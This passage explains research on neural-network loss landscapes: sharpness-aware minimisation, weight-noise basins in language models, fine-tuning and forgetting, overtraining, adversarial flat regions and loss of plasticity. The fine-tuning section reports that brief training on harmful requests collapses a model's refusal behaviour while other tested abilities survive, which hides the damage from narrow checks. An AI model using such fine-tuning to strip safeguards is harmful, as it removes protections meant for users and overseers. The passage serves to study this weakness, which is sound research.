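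Experiments have also given mixed results. Walter and colleagues cite two studies in which sharpness often reflected the training settings more than how well the network generalised.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

In 2021, Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which looks for flat regions during training. It tries to minimise the highest loss within a small distance *ρ* of the current weights. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long, so each step of SAM uses an approximation:

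1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move a distance *ρ* in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and use the new gradient to take an ordinary downhill step.

Each step needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary gradient descent.

Suppose the two-weight network has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.6, and both *ρ* and the step size are 0.1. The gradient is (0.12, 0.40), so the uphill move takes the weights to about (2.03, 0.70). The gradient there is (0.29, 0.83), and subtracting a tenth of it from the original weights gives (1.97, 0.52).

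This step lowers *a*² − *b*² from 3.64 to 3.62. An ordinary gradient step leaves it almost unchanged, so gradient descent with small steps ends at a sharp minimum if it starts with very unequal weights. Repeated SAM steps bring the weights close to *a* = *b* = 1, the flattest minimum.

According to Walter and colleagues, SAM and similar methods have improved accuracy on new data for various kinds of network. These methods also change other aspects of training, so this does not prove that flatness caused the improvement.

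### Basins and cliffs in language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested how language models respond when all their weights change at once. They added increasing amounts of random noise to three chat models, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights, then tested the models' general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests.

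A little noise hardly affected the scores, but beyond a certain amount they collapsed. The table gives the coding scores of one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues call the region of nearly constant scores a basin. This is not the kind of basin described in earlier sections.

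The basin's floor is flat partly because each answer counts as either right or wrong, so a model can become less confident without losing a point. When the test instead used the probabilities the model assigns to answers, the landscape was smooth. But the scoring may not explain all of the flatness, because the noise often changed an answer's wording while the final result stayed correct.

They also searched for the most damaging direction, using changes of the same overall size. Every ability collapsed at the smallest change they plotted. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the worst one, so random noise rarely reveals such a sharp drop.

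The paper estimates, with 99 percent confidence, that more than 90 percent of directions leave Qwen's safety score unchanged at a given noise level. However, the noise levels it reports are inconsistent, so the basin's width is less certain than its general shape.

Larger models had wider basins. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the version with 0.5 billion weights had almost no basin, and the 32-billion version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. The cliff in the worst direction appeared in every model tested for it. Greater size therefore seems to protect a model against random changes, but these results give no reason to expect protection against deliberately harmful ones.

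### What fine-tuning does to existing abilities

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, which is neither random nor usually the worst. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and measured the model's abilities as its weights moved further in each direction.

With further training on data similar to the original, safety held up over about the same range as with random noise. One pass through Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin with a steeper drop. Ten steps of training on harmful requests led in a direction where safety collapsed quickly but general knowledge, mathematics and coding survived, so a developer who checked only those three abilities would have missed the damage.

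Earlier experiments by Qi and colleagues, which the paper cites, show how large the effect can be. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 with five passes through ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. In a separate test, fine-tuning the same model on harmless Alpaca data raised the rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent.

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage that any fine-tuning can do. Suppose a model's average score is *p* when its weights contain random noise with standard deviation *σ*. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance *d*, the noisy model's average score is still at least

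Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.9 and *σ* = 0.003, moving a distance of 0.003 leaves a guaranteed score of 0.61. But the shortest fine-tuning run they list moved the weights about 0.07, and at that distance the guarantee is practically zero. The formula has to allow for the worst direction, so it can't take advantage of the fact that most directions do little harm.

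Their remedy is to add fresh random noise to the weights before computing each gradient during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They tried this on a model with 127 million weights, then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca and measured its loss on the kind of text used in pre-training.

| Pre-training method | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
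|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.94 | 3.49 |
| With noise in the weights | 2.97 | 3.37 |

Adding noise made the model slightly worse at first, but the model then forgot less and learned the new material at almost the same rate. The noise also reduced forgetting more than SAM did. The experiment used a very small model, so the benefit for larger models is uncertain.

### Deep and wide regions during pre-training

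Sharpness also limits how fast a network can learn. On the loss *λx*²/2, which has curvature *λ*, each step of gradient descent multiplies *x* by 1 − *ηλ*, where *η* is the learning rate. If *η* is greater than 2/*λ*, *x* grows instead of shrinking. With a curvature of 1,000, the learning rate must stay below 0.002.

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked sharpness in models with 93 and 170 million weights. Sharpness was very high after the first update, then fell steeply. When the learning rate reached its full value within 16 steps, the loss jumped, then stalled for a while. This helps explain why developers usually start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually.

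Later in training, the shape of the landscape depended on how noisy the gradients were. Each gradient is an average over a batch of text, so smaller batches give noisier gradients. After 20,480 steps, models trained on batches of about 0.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) were in wider regions with a higher loss than models trained on batches of 7.8 million tokens.

Zhou and colleagues explain this trade-off with a formula from statistical physics. In the long run, the probability of being near a particular minimum is proportional to exp(−*F*/*τ*), where

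*F* = *L* + (*τ*/2) ln det *H*.

Here *L* is the loss at the minimum, det *H* is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and *τ* measures the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

Suppose a network with one weight has two minima, one with a curvature of 1,000 and a flatter one with a curvature of 1, where the loss is 0.01 higher. The network spends about 0.1 percent of its time near the flatter minimum if *τ* is 0.001, and about 92 percent if *τ* is 0.01.

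The formula implies that lowering the learning rate has the same effect as enlarging the batch. In the experiments, dividing the learning rate by 16 gave nearly the same loss curve as multiplying the batch size by 16. The theory assumes extremely small steps and enough time for the probabilities to settle, but a real training run may meet neither condition.

### Robustness to changed inputs

In a linear model with one weight, the output is *wx*, so raising the input *x* by 1 percent has the same effect as raising the weight *w* by 1 percent. This suggests that a network at a flat minimum should also cope well with changed inputs.

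Walter and colleagues examined whether this holds in deep networks that classify images. The argument still works for the last layer, whose inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. For one image, they calculate the last layer's sharpness as

‖*w*‖² ‖*φ*‖² Σ *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*),

where *w* is the layer's weights, *φ* is the features, and *pⱼ* is the probability the network gives to class *j*. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.002 when it is 99.9 percent confident. The correct answer does not appear in the formula, so a network can be in an equally flat region whether it is confidently right or confidently wrong.

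They observed this during attacks on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Each attack changed an image slightly over ten steps to make the network misclassify it. Sharpness rose to a peak where the predicted class changed, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong answer. They call such flat regions of confident error the "uncanny valley".

Another test multiplied the last layer's weights by up to 50. With the largest factor, the loss barely changed early in an attack, then suddenly shot up. The network was flatter by this measure, but an attacker needed exactly the same change to the image to alter its answer, because multiplying every class score by the same positive number can't change which score is highest.

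They conclude that flatness gives robustness only to small changes around each input, and they derive a formula for how much the loss can rise. Opazo found an error in that formula. The formula assumes that the slope of the loss is zero for every training example, but at a minimum only the average slope has to be zero.

Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. A network does best by giving label 1 a probability of 2/3. The slopes for the three examples then cancel out, although none is zero. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by about 0.0023, more than 210 times the supposed maximum.

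A corrected formula adds the slope, which the original omitted, to the curvature term. Omitting the slope also matters in trained networks. On five image classifiers, Opazo shifted the last layer's inputs in the steepest direction by up to 0.3 percent of their size. In all 10,240 cases, the loss rose by more than the curvature term alone predicted. The correction affects the guarantee but not the observation that attacks can end in flat regions.

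### Language models with too much pre-training

More pre-training can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning, although developers usually expect it to help. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. After instruction tuning, the version with more pre-training did over 2 percent worse on several standard tests. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and suggest that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to any later change in its weights.

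*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes this sensitivity to the learning rate. In ordinary gradient descent, sharpness often rises to about 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate, and then stays near that level. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which lets sharpness rise further. If the rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the limit rises from 2,000 to 20,000.

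The trade-off that Zhou and colleagues described leads to the same prediction, because a lower learning rate favours deeper and narrower regions. This pattern is unproven for large language models, since their training uses noisy gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. But Rofin and colleagues cite a study in which rounding a model's weights caused larger errors after its learning rate had fallen, as expected if the model had become sharper.

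They also tested how the learning rate during fine-tuning affects forgetting. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on a set of conversations, using several learning rates. When two runs had reached the same loss on the conversations, the one with the higher rate generally did worse on six tests of general ability.

This may be because runs with a high learning rate moved further from the original model to reach the same loss. In the measurements, doubling the length of a step moved a model's internal representations about twice as far but lowered the loss by less than twice as much.

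The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate during fine-tuning, though this takes more steps. Rofin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Watts and colleagues in which controlling sharpness during pre-training reduced later forgetting.

Chen and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this one. The basin in their small model grew wider throughout pre-training, so they suggest that longer training might protect a model during fine-tuning. Both findings could be correct, because Chen and colleagues' model was trained on only about 160 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B had been trained on about 2,000 per weight by 2.3 trillion tokens. A network might become flatter early in training and more sensitive much later. Researchers could separate the effect of training length from that of the learning rate by training models for different lengths of time and ending them all at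 the same learning rate.

### Losing the ability to learn

Overtrained models forget old abilities too easily. A network can also become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 by training image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy was close to 90 percent on early tasks, but by about the 2,000th it fell to roughly the level of a linear classifier. The researchers measured accuracy only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not explain the decline.

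ReLU units are part of the cause. If a unit's weighted sum is negative for every input, it always outputs zero and its weights receive no gradient, so gradient descent can't revive it. Dohare and colleagues found more of these dead units as training went on, along with larger weights and less variety in the features the networks computed.

The main remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a tiny share of the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights. Networks trained this way kept learning throughout the sequence of tasks. Penalising large weights also helped.

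Protecting old abilities and restoring the ability to learn can require opposite measures. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained language models as quick to learn new features and quick to forget old ones, so smaller changes to their weights help protect old abilities, but they would not revive a dead unit. Dohare and colleagues tested networks far smaller than current language models, on long sequences of abruptly changing tasks. But developers usually fine-tune a language model only a few times, so they may see it forget long before it loses the ability to learn.
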